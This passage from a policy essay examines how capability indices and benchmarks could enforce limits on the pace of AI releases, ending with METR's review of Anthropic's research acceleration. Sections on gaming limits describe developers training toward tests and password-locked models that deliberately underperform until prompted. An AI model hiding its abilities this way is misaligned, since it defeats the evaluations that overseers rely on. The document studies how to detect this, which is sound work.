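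The assessor then has to decide how much effort to spend on getting the best out of each model. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. Its designers ran models in several harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one called Pi and 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models, which are the ones the assessor has to judge against a limit.

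A single plain harness can miss progress, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR does not test models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, although much of the change programmers noticed during 2025 came from those tools. If an assessor allows better tools, it should set a budget, such as a fixed number of engineer-days, that is the same for the reference model and the new one. Otherwise a developer could make a gain look small by tuning the old model's setup for months and testing the new one in a basic harness.

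### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Zvi noted in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Epoch AI had begun to review benchmarks and that some common ones had severe issues. One of them is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that scores a model's code with automated tests. Epoch AI's September 2026 review rates it as flawed.

OpenAI had audited the benchmark in February, examining 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

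The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. If a model can't pass those 82, its best attainable score is about 84%, and a rise from 75% to 80% is a rise from 90% to 96% of what is attainable. In log-odds, that gain is about 0.9, compared with 0.3 when calculated from the raw scores. An assessor who didn't know about the faulty tests would underestimate this step by a factor of three.

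Leaked answers make unfair tests a bigger problem, because a model that remembers the original programmer's fix can pass a test that unfairly demands exactly that fix. So near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect better memory. The measured gain is too large if only the new model has seen the answers, and too small if only the reference model has.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes differential item functioning, an analysis that educational testers developed to find biased questions. The tester compares people of equal overall ability from different groups and looks for questions on which one group does unexpectedly well. An assessor could do the same with AI models, grouping them by developer. If one company's models solve 70% of some set of questions and equally capable models from other companies solve 40%, the company may have trained on those questions.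 Its models may also just be good at that topic, so the gap is a reason to check the training data but doesn't prove that the company trained on the questions.

### Gaming a limit

Developers currently want high scores, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use. A permitted step complicates this incentive, because the developer wants the new model to score low and the reference model to score high.

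A company can then hide part of a model's gain by training the previous model to the test. Suppose a company's model has a true score of 150, but training on benchmark-like questions raises its measured score to 153. If the next model has a true score of 158 and gets no such training, the measured gain is 5 points and the true gain is 8. The inflated score uses up some of the room under the first model's own limit, so this only helps if the company had room to spare. Fresh questions of the same kind would expose it, because the first model's score would fall on them and the second model's would not.

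Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, but AI Futures Project's suggestion to train the model further has some experimental support. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password.

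The check works because a model that already has a skill recovers it after a few examples, while a model that lacks it needs many more. A company could still argue that the auditor's training created the ability. The auditor can answer this by giving the reference model the same training and comparing the two. The auditor needs a way to train the company's model, which a public interface usually does not offer, and somebody has to pay for the check at every release.

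### When the set changes

Even an honest, well-run index has to change its benchmarks every year or two, as the old ones saturate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines scores from a changing set of evaluations. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on one version of the index and 53 on version 4.3, which the company announced in September 2026.

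Suppose a successor had then scored 57 on version 4.3. It would seem four points worse than Astra by the old score of 61, but it would be four points better by the new score of 53. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, and Zvi reported the leading models tied at 62 when Fable 5.2 ran at a high setting below its maximum. The top score had risen nine points since the September table, and a reader can't tell from the two numbers how much of that came from better models and how much from new questions.

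METR's time horizons moved in a similar way. On the first version of its task suite, the GPT-4 of March 2023 had a 50% horizon of about five minutes and the GPT-4 of November 2023 about nine. On version 1.1, both are at about four minutes. The gain of almost one doubling disappeared, so the November model would have exceeded a strict limit on the old suite but not on the new one.

The ECI is steadier because its fit accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but its values also change. One Epoch AI table lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 and another lists it at 142.67, a difference of about 7% of a five-point step.

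Adding a benchmark can change existing index scores, partly because it adds evidence about every model that takes it and partly because the index is anchored to two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so if a new benchmark widens the gap between them on the raw scale, each index point covers a larger raw difference. On the paper's raw scale the gap is 0.84, and a model 0.21 above GPT-5 scores 155. If the gap became 0.90, the same model would score 154.7, even if it were still 0.21 above GPT-5. If the permitted step from GPT-5 were 4.8 points, the model would exceed the limit before the revision but be within it afterward.

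### How schools link one exam to the next

Testing organisations write new exams every year because candidates remember questions and pass them on, but scores still have to mean the same thing each year. The usual method is to repeat some questions. Suppose last year's class and this year's class each got 60% on their own exam, but on the 20 questions that appeared in both, last year's class got 70% right and this year's got 60%.

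This year's class is therefore weaker, by 0.44 in log-odds, and it got the same overall score only because the new exam is easier. If all the questions have a slope of 1 and the questions within each exam are about equally hard, somebody who scores 60% on the new exam would have scored about 49% on the old one. Psychometricians call this conversion equating. Truong and Koyejo list it among the methods that AI evaluation could borrow to compare models that took different sets of questions.

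The shared questions have to resemble the whole exam. If they were all algebra and this year's class had an excellent algebra teacher, the examiner would wrongly conclude that the class was stronger overall. A common rule of thumb, from Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, is that shared questions should make up at least a fifth of a test. Examiners also check for shared questions that have suddenly become easier, usually because they have leaked, and leave them out of the calculation.

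An assessor can run a stored model on both versions of a benchmark in full, as the corrected FrontierMath set would have required. A school can hardly give the same pupils two full exams, because pupils get tired and learn from the first, but a stored model does not. Developers withdraw old models, however, so a rule should require them to keep every reference model available to the assessor.

A workable procedure for revising an index used as a limit might look like this:

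1. The assessor freezes a version. It publishes the harness, the settings, the calculation and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and for private tasks a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. A new model's scores then determine only its own capability and can't move the reference model.
2. The assessor builds the next version before the current one wears out, for instance when the best model passes 80% on half of the benchmarks. At least a fifth of the old set stays in.
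3. For an overlap period of perhaps six months, the assessor runs each new model on both versions, along with some ten earlier ones from different developers, most of them near the frontier.
4. The assessor publishes a conversion between the versions, with its margin of error, and converts the permitted step as well.

If a hard benchmark turns out to be easier than the fit assumed, an index that updates itself will lower its difficulty rating, but a frozen index will overstate the gain until the next revision. For a safety limit, overstating the gain is better than understating it, though developers will complain.

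Regulators can easily forget to convert the permitted step when an index changes version. Suppose that three models scoring 140, 150 and 160 on the old version score 138, 146 and 154 on the new one. The new score is then 0.8 times the old score plus 26, so a step of five old points equals four new ones. A regulator that kept the limit at five points would unintentionally relax it by a quarter.

No conversion formula is accurate for every model. If a fourth model scores 150 on the old version and 149 on the new, where the formula predicts 146, it is probably strong in whatever the new benchmarks cover. Such a model could pass a limit under one version and fail it under the other, so the rule has to specify beforehand which result counts. Requiring a pass on both versions during the overlap is the cautious choice, and it removes the developer's incentive to time a release to the more favourable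 version.

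## Setting the size of the limit and testing a model against it

Once the benchmark set is frozen, an assessor can apply a limit to a real model. The rule must specify the reference model and when the developer must hand over the new one. The assessor then runs both models on the whole set, computes the gain and its margin of error, and uses criteria set in advance to decide whether the result stops the new model. Past releases show fairly well how these choices would have worked out.

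### Which model to start from

The nearest thing to a working precedent is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others wrote it. Its safety chapter relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025.

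The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer must have all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters (the numerical values set during training). Companies rarely give that to a rival, so in practice a developer uses one of its own models as the reference.

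A rule that measures the step from the frontier also tends to set the limit too high, because the highest measured value often belongs to a model whose score was raised by measurement error. If four models are equally capable and each index value has an independent error of one point, the highest of the four will be about one point too high on average. The limit for the next model will then be about one point too high, which is a third of a three-point step. Averaging the top few models would remove most of the error.

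### When to measure

The time between OpenAI's o1 and o3 depends heavily on which date is used. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of models lists o1 as published on 5 December 2024 and released on 17 December 2024, and o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. The gap is fifteen days by publication date and four months by release date, though the version of o3 that OpenAI released may have differed from the one it first announced.

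An assessor could measure a model when training ends, before the company starts using it internally, or before release. A measurement at the end of training gives the earliest warning but is probably too low, because engineers have not yet built the tools and prompts that get the most out of the model. The EU code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market. By then the company may have spent months using the model to build its successor, which is what many supporters of pacing worry about most.

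METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, sets separate conditions for developing, internally using and releasing a model. A pacing rule could similarly require measurements before internal use and before release, and count the higher value. The EU code also calls for lightweight automated tests at trigger points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute. A developer would learn from these tests that it was heading past the limit while it could still stop training.

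The code suggests spending at least 20 business days on most evaluations of serious risks. Epoch AI finds that the leading models since GPT-4 have held the top position for a median of about seven weeks, so a rival could easily take that position while an assessor is still testing. The rule should therefore fix the reference model on the day the developer submits the new one.

### A three-point limit on past records

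Epoch AI's table of record-setting models can be used to test a limit on past data. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a limit of three points above the previous record would have stopped two models. These were o1-preview and o1, early reasoning models from OpenAI that beat the previous record by 5.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

The frontier then rose another 18.6 points, from o1's 142.7 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, in fifteen steps that were each under the three-point limit. Some steps were tiny, such as the 0.3 points by which GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day. With a new record every seven weeks, a three-point limit allows a rise of about 22 points a year, and the frontier has been climbing at about 14.

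This test treats a blocked model as if it had been released anyway and become the next reference. If OpenAI had held back o1-preview, the reference would have stayed at 130, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value, and o1 would have been almost 13 points above it. A more realistic test would count only models the rule would have allowed, and would treat a held model as released once another model raised the reference to within three points of it.

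The December 2025 edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to study the trend, lists enough models to run this test from GPT-4 onwards:

| Model held back | Gain over the best permitted model | Model that closed the gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 4.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 days |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 34 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.7 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |

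The limit would have delayed three models by 84 days in total and barely slowed the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 would have passed by 0.1 points, and o1 would then have passed by 0.05. The calculation assumes that developers would have released the same models on the same dates, which is doubtful. A company with a strong model waiting would have had a clear incentive to release a weaker one early to reduce the gap between the frontier and the stronger model.

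The limit also stops different models in the two editions. In the December edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro comes between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so o1-preview gains only 2.9 points and passes. Gemini 3 Pro fails in that edition with a gain of 3.7 points but passes in the June 2026 table with 2.95. Only o1 fails in both. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven in a single batch, so a limit this small needs a frozen version of the index.

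### The same limit, developer by developer

The result is very different if each company starts from its own best earlier model. Here is one large step by each of five companies, according to the June table:

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 (April 2025) | Muse Spark, 154.6 (April 2026) | 21.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.2 (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 (November 2025) | 7.3 |
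| xAI | Grok-3 mini, 141.1 (April 2025) | Grok 4, 147.1 (July 2025) | 6.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.6 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.6 (February 2026) | 5.9 |
| OpenAI | o1, 142.7 (December 2024) | o3, 147.1 (April 2025) | 4.4 |

A three-point limit would have stopped all five of the new models if measured from each company's own last model, but none of them if measured from the frontier. Muse Spark and Grok 4 were below the frontier when they came out, and Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 were less than three points above it.

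The stricter rule is hardest to defend in Meta's case. Muse Spark was more than three points behind the best model of its day, yet Meta would have needed eight releases to reach its score from Llama 4 Maverick. A new company would have no earlier model to measure from. But a company that jumps 21 points in a year has little experience of running a model at the new level.

Even the stricter rule permits most progress. Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 to Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 in eight steps over less than sixteen months, and seven of those steps were below three points. The last two steps came twelve days apart. Anthropic's best model gained 4.7 points in the 54 days between Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in early June, with no single step reaching three points.

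A developer could also deliberately split a large gain into small steps. During training, companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, which get steadily stronger. A developer with a model nine points above the reference could release a checkpoint at three points on Monday, another at six on Tuesday, and the finished model on Wednesday.

### Limiting the total

A limit per model therefore needs a limit on the total gain over time. The simplest way to set one is to require a minimum interval between models, which anybody can check from the release dates. But a company that releases a model half a point better, perhaps to fix a safety problem, has to wait as long as if the model had gained the full three points. Companies would probably save up their improvements and release each model just under the limit.

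A rolling window compares a new model with the best model of some months earlier, regardless of what came out in between. Suppose a model may score at most seven points above the best model of six months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro would have failed because it was 10.8 points above GPT-5 Pro, the best model six months earlier, though it was only 2.7 points above the previous record. GPT-5.4 Pro would also have failed, at 7.9 points. Muse Spark (4.1 points), Grok 4 (4.4) and Gemini 3 Pro (6.3) would have passed.

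The frontier advances about seven points in six months, so this limit would block sudden jumps without slowing the average pace. A legislator who wanted a slowdown would choose a lower number. The six-month window also suits the limit's purpose better than a chain of steps, because the public has had at least that long to learn how the reference model fails. Companies that are behind can catch up, and one company's release doesn't reduce how far another may advance.

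The third design is an allowance that builds up over time, say one point a month, which developers use when they release a model. Starting from o1 in December 2024, the frontier would have accumulated enough allowance for GPT-5.5 Pro in early July 2026, about ten weeks after its actual release. A small fix uses only as many points as it gains, so developers have no reason to save up improvements. Unused allowance needs a cap, because otherwise a two-year pause would permit a jump of 24 points.

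If all companies share one allowance, each has an incentive to use it up before its rivals do, which creates the race that pacing is meant to calm. Separate allowances avoid this but preserve the leader's advantage. Developers would also dispute each measurement, because even a fraction of a point matters when half a point equals about two weeks.

The rolling window seems the best of these, combined with a cap of perhaps four or five points on any single model. Without that cap, one model could raise the frontier by the full seven points after six months without gains.

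### How uncertain a gain is

The December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index scores Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That interval is 6.8 points wide, more than twice the largest of the fifteen steps after o1.

Much of the error in the two models' scores is common to both, so an assessor can't judge the uncertainty of a gain by checking whether the two models' intervals overlap. If a benchmark is easier than the index assumes, for example, every model that did well on it is rated too high. Suppose one plausible fit puts the reference model at 148.0 and the new one at 151.2, and another puts them at 153.0 and 155.8. Each model's score differs by about five points between the fits, but the gain changes only from 3.2 to 2.8.

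The June 2026 table strongly suggests that much of the error is shared between models. It gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, although GPT-5 is one of the two anchors and its value is set at 150 by convention. The interval therefore probably reflects uncertainty about the whole scale, which would affect other models as well.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together. If each value has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is 2.8 points. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 1.3 points. An assessor who has the thousands of plausible fits from the Bayesian version of the index only needs to compute the gain in each one and measure the spread of the results.

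Testing both models on the same benchmarks means they share more of the error, and shared error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Errors specific to one model remain, such as an unusual strength on one benchmark. As a rough estimate, suppose ten benchmarks still separate the two models, each score is typically off by 10 percentage points, and an index point is worth three percentage points on each benchmark. The standard error of a model's index is then about 3.3 points with one benchmark and 1.05 with ten, and the standard error of the gain between two models is about 1.5. The last two figures are larger if errors on similar benchmarks are correlated.

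### Which results should stop a model

With a limit of three points, the obvious rule is to stop the model if its estimated gain is above three. A more cautious rule stops it if the upper end of the 90% interval is above three, so the developer has to show that the gain is small enough. The opposite rule stops a model only if the lower end is above three, and the assessor has to show that the gain is too large. If the standard error is 1.5 points and the errors follow a normal distribution, the rules stop models this often:

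| True gain | Stopped by the estimate | Stopped by the upper end | Stopped by the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 36% | under 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 84% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 99% | 16% |
| 6 | 98% | over 99% | 64% |

A model that has gained exactly three points is within the limit, but a test that compares the estimate with the limit stops it half the time, and one that compares the upper end of the interval stops it 95% of the time. Using the upper end also stops more than a third of models that haven't improved at all, and a developer that wanted a 90% chance of passing would have to release a model 1.4 points weaker than its last one. Using the lower end lets through more than a third of models that gained six points, twice the limit.

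The lower-end rule also rewards developers for noisy tests, so it gives them an incentive to use fewer benchmarks and fewer runs, whereas the upper-end rule encourages more of both. For a safety limit, this is a strong reason to use the upper end, provided that the limit is large enough for the rule to be workable.

A three-point limit is hard to test with the benchmarks available. For a model with a true two-point gain to pass 80% of the time under the upper-end rule, the standard error would have to fall from 1.5 to 0.4. That takes about 14 times as many independent benchmarks, or 140 instead of ten, and the whole ECI uses a little over 50. Noise is still a large constraint under a seven-point limit over six months. With a standard error of 1.5, a developer that wanted a 90% chance of passing could aim for a gain of at most 2.6 points. With a standard error of 0.75, it could aim for 4.8.

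Measurement error sets a minimum size for the limit, because it stays roughly the same however far apart the two models are. A legislator who wants half the current pace should therefore allow seven points in a year rather than three and a half in six months. The maximum depends on how far experience with one model carries over to the next, and past data provide little evidence about that. Only two record steps since GPT-4 have exceeded three points, which is too few to tell whether large steps bring more surprises than small ones.

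The rule also has to limit retesting. A model with a true gain of four points passes the estimate rule 25% of the time, but if the developer could submit it three times and keep the best result, it would pass 58% of the time. If the assessor allows repeated tests, it should average them.

### One overall test or a test on every benchmark

The EU code compares models benchmark by benchmark. A model counts as similarly safe or safer only if its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. It doesn't qualify if the developer foresees a materially different way for it to cause the risk, or knows of a difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

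In terms of a pacing rule, the permitted step is zero, though the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk. The code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, which is in tension with the tolerance for a "negligible" excess. The code quantifies neither phrase.

Testing each benchmark separately catches uneven gains that an average hides. Suppose a new model scores 30 percentage points higher than the old one on two hacking benchmarks and 1.5 points lower on 38 others. Its average score barely changes, so it would stay within an overall limit but fail the code's test.

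Testing each benchmark separately against a margin produces many false alarms. If two models are equally good on 20 benchmarks, the new one will exceed a margin of two standard errors on at least one benchmark 37% of the time, and a margin of one standard error 97% of the time. Adding benchmarks raises this rate, so a developer has an incentive to choose few.

False alarms are tolerable under the Code of Practice because a model that fails the comparison is not banned. Its developer only has to carry out the parts of the assessment that it would otherwise have skipped. A model that passes needs no independent external evaluation, according to the copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that its developer need not publish summaries. Under a pacing rule, by contrast, a false alarm could delay a product for months.

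The result also depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the AI Act's list of risky abilities and tendencies, and argue that the benchmarks were not designed to measure the risks the code covers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a European Commission study, proposes a dual trigger based on both capabilities and safety benchmarks.

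A pacing rule could use the index to decide whether a model passes, and single benchmarks to decide whether it needs closer inspection. Inspection would follow if the gain on any benchmark were more than twice what the permitted step predicts. For a three-point step on the index and a starting benchmark score of 50%, that threshold is 62% on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and 78% on one as steep as ARC-AGI's. Since inspection burdens the developer much less than a ban, the assessor could accept some false alarms.

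The code also guards against a gradual drift like the one medical researchers call biocreep. A new drug may be approved for being almost as good as the last one, and after several such approvals the newest may be much worse than the original. AI models' capabilities could drift upwards in the same way if each model were allowed to exceed the last by a small margin of error. The code requires the reference model to have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it because it was compared with an earlier model probably can't serve as the next reference.

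### When a finished model exceeds the limit

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the code has developers decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Safeguards don't lower a model's value on a capability index, so a developer whose model exceeds the limit in a pacing rule has to do something else.

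A company whose model exceeds the limit can hold the model back. Under an allowance of one point a month, the company would wait two months if the model were two points over, and under a rolling window it would wait until the frontier of six months earlier had risen far enough. Somebody could still steal the model in the meantime, and the company could keep using it for research unless the rule forbids that. For models above certain risk levels, METR's template requires strong protection against theft before development begins.

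Another option is to restrict access. In METR's template, a developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking or biological abilities, and routes requests from everybody else to a weaker model. This helps if the limit is meant to prevent misuse, but it doesn't stop a company from using the model to speed up its own research.

A developer can also release a weaker version, since companies often make smaller models of the same generation anyway. GPT-5.4 scores 156.2 in the June table, GPT-5.4 mini 149.0 and GPT-5.4 nano 146.5. But a smaller model can still exceed the limit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.5 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would have broken a three-point limit measured from Google's own last model.

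A model that its developer has trained to refuse or to answer badly may still have all its original ability, unlike an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model, which has less. Experiments on password-locked models showed that a few examples can often bring a hidden skill back. The assessor should therefore try to undo such training before measuring the model, especially if the developer plans to publish the parameters, because then anybody can try to undo it.

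The rule also has to specify whether a restricted or weakened release can serve as the next reference. If a model available to only fifty vetted customers counts in full, a developer can raise its own limit without learning much about how the model behaves in ordinary use. It would be safer to accept a model as a reference only at the capability level the public has used, and only after several months of that use.

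## Judging the speed of progress with an index: Anthropic's AECI and METR's review

A regulator could also measure how fast a company's models improve over many releases, instead of judging each model separately. Anthropic comes closest to doing this. It has its own version of Epoch AI's index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, which it uses to help judge whether AI is speeding up its research so much that it needs stronger safeguards. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week review conducted inside the company. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold.

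### The index and the slope ratio

The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to a much larger set of scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the private set to the public one, so a Claude model at 160 on the AECI is not necessarily as capable as a rival at 160 on the ECI.

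Anthropic publishes AECI results in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. The first card to include them was the one for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. That card shows the results only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values that a statistician read off the chart.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the AECI against time for each of its models that beat all its earlier ones. It fits one straight line up to a break date and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. If the AECI rose 14 points per year before the break and 21 points per year after it, the slope ratio is 1.5.

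The ratio has no unit, so stretching the whole scale would not change it. But a point still has to mean about the same thing before and after the break.

### What the policy counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans for increasingly dangerous models. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. Anthropic could have a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, usually called dramatic acceleration.

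The policy defines a doubling as two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

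The slope ratio measures only the pace of progress, and only against one baseline. The policy requires comparing the pace with both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 14 points a year on average before the break, but 18 points a year during their best long stretch. If they now gain 28 points a year, the slope ratio is 2, but the pace is only 1.6 times that of the best stretch.

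Because the index reacts late, Anthropic also looks at earlier signs, such as how much its staff use AI and how much faster they think it makes them. These signs are much harder to convert into a rate of progress.

### One model far above the line

Anthropic updated its analysis in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in mid-April 2026. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the passage. Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of about 13.6 points a year through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above.

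At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. The newsletter version of the same essay, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, converts the whole jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into METR's time horizons. The result is 2.86 doublings in two months, from about 12 hours to 87 hours. That figure relies on a relationship between the index and time horizons that was fitted to much weaker models.

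The acceleration such a jump implies depends on the break date. Suppose, for simplicity, that every model before the break lies exactly on the old line and the new line runs straight from the break to Mythos Preview.

| Break date | Time from break to Mythos Preview | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| October 2025 | 6 months | 25 | 1.9 |
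| April 2025 | 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

The model and its score are the same in every row. A company that wanted to stay below a ratio of 2 could choose the earliest of these dates, and a critic could choose the latest. Anthropic's real fit is steadier than this example because it includes the other models after the break, but there were very few of those in April 2026.

Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview was already stronger and only record-setting models count. The commenter on LessWrong took Opus 4.7's ordinary score as a sign that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research much. But Opus 4.7 came out within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so Mythos had little time to contribute to it.

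### Why Mythos Preview got two verdicts

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not released an official score for Mythos Preview on the public index, but that outside estimates put the model on the trend that began in 2024.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher on Epoch's software engineering index than their general index values predict, and lower on its mathematics index, although the mathematics gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If Anthropic's private benchmarks lean towards software, the AECI would give software gains more weight than the public index does. Outsiders can't check this because most of the AECI's benchmarks are private.

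The two trend lines also describe different things. The AECI line goes through Anthropic's own models, and the public line goes through the best model from any developer. A company that is behind the leaders and then catches up will rise above its own line while it only reaches the public one. Epoch AI's June 2026 table shows that this happened to Anthropic's released models:

| | February 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | Pace before November, points a year | Pace after November, points a year |
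|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 141.8 | 149.6 | 161.0 | 10 | 21 |
| Best model from any developer | 142.7 | 153.4 | 161.3 | 14 | 15 |

Anthropic's pace on the public index doubled after November 2025, while the frontier's pace hardly changed. Anthropic was almost four points behind the leader that month and level with it by June. Each row of the table depends on three scores with sizeable errors, so the exact ratios are not reliable. But the table shows how a regulator could use the same data to find that one company's pace had doubled and that the industry's had not increased.

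### METR's assessment

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then let METR look much more closely.

METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to Zvi, they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, surveys, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents.

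METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR limits this estimate to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish is the AECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier slope was the 13.6 points a year given in the Opus 4.7 card, the models now gain about 26 points a year, with an interval of 20 to 38. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when the data were analyzed in other ways, though Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that almost every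 version came out near 2.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

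The timing fits this guess, because the slope steepened around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal polls. A company whose staff were all truly 12 times as productive would probably have sped up by far more than a factor of two, unless compute or something else limited it.

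METR looked for such limits in algorithms, compute and data, and saw none that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it got more information.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable,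 but it would apply to almost any public audit of a company's speed.

METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. Besides the AECI's focus on easily checked tasks, Chan and Huamani mention in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR also found that the AECI had sometimes understated gains in real-world effects. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where scores have not sped up much even though AI systems have begun to settle famous open problems.

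### A faster trend, a single jump or catching up

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the AECI data differently, and Rodriguez calls his reading the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

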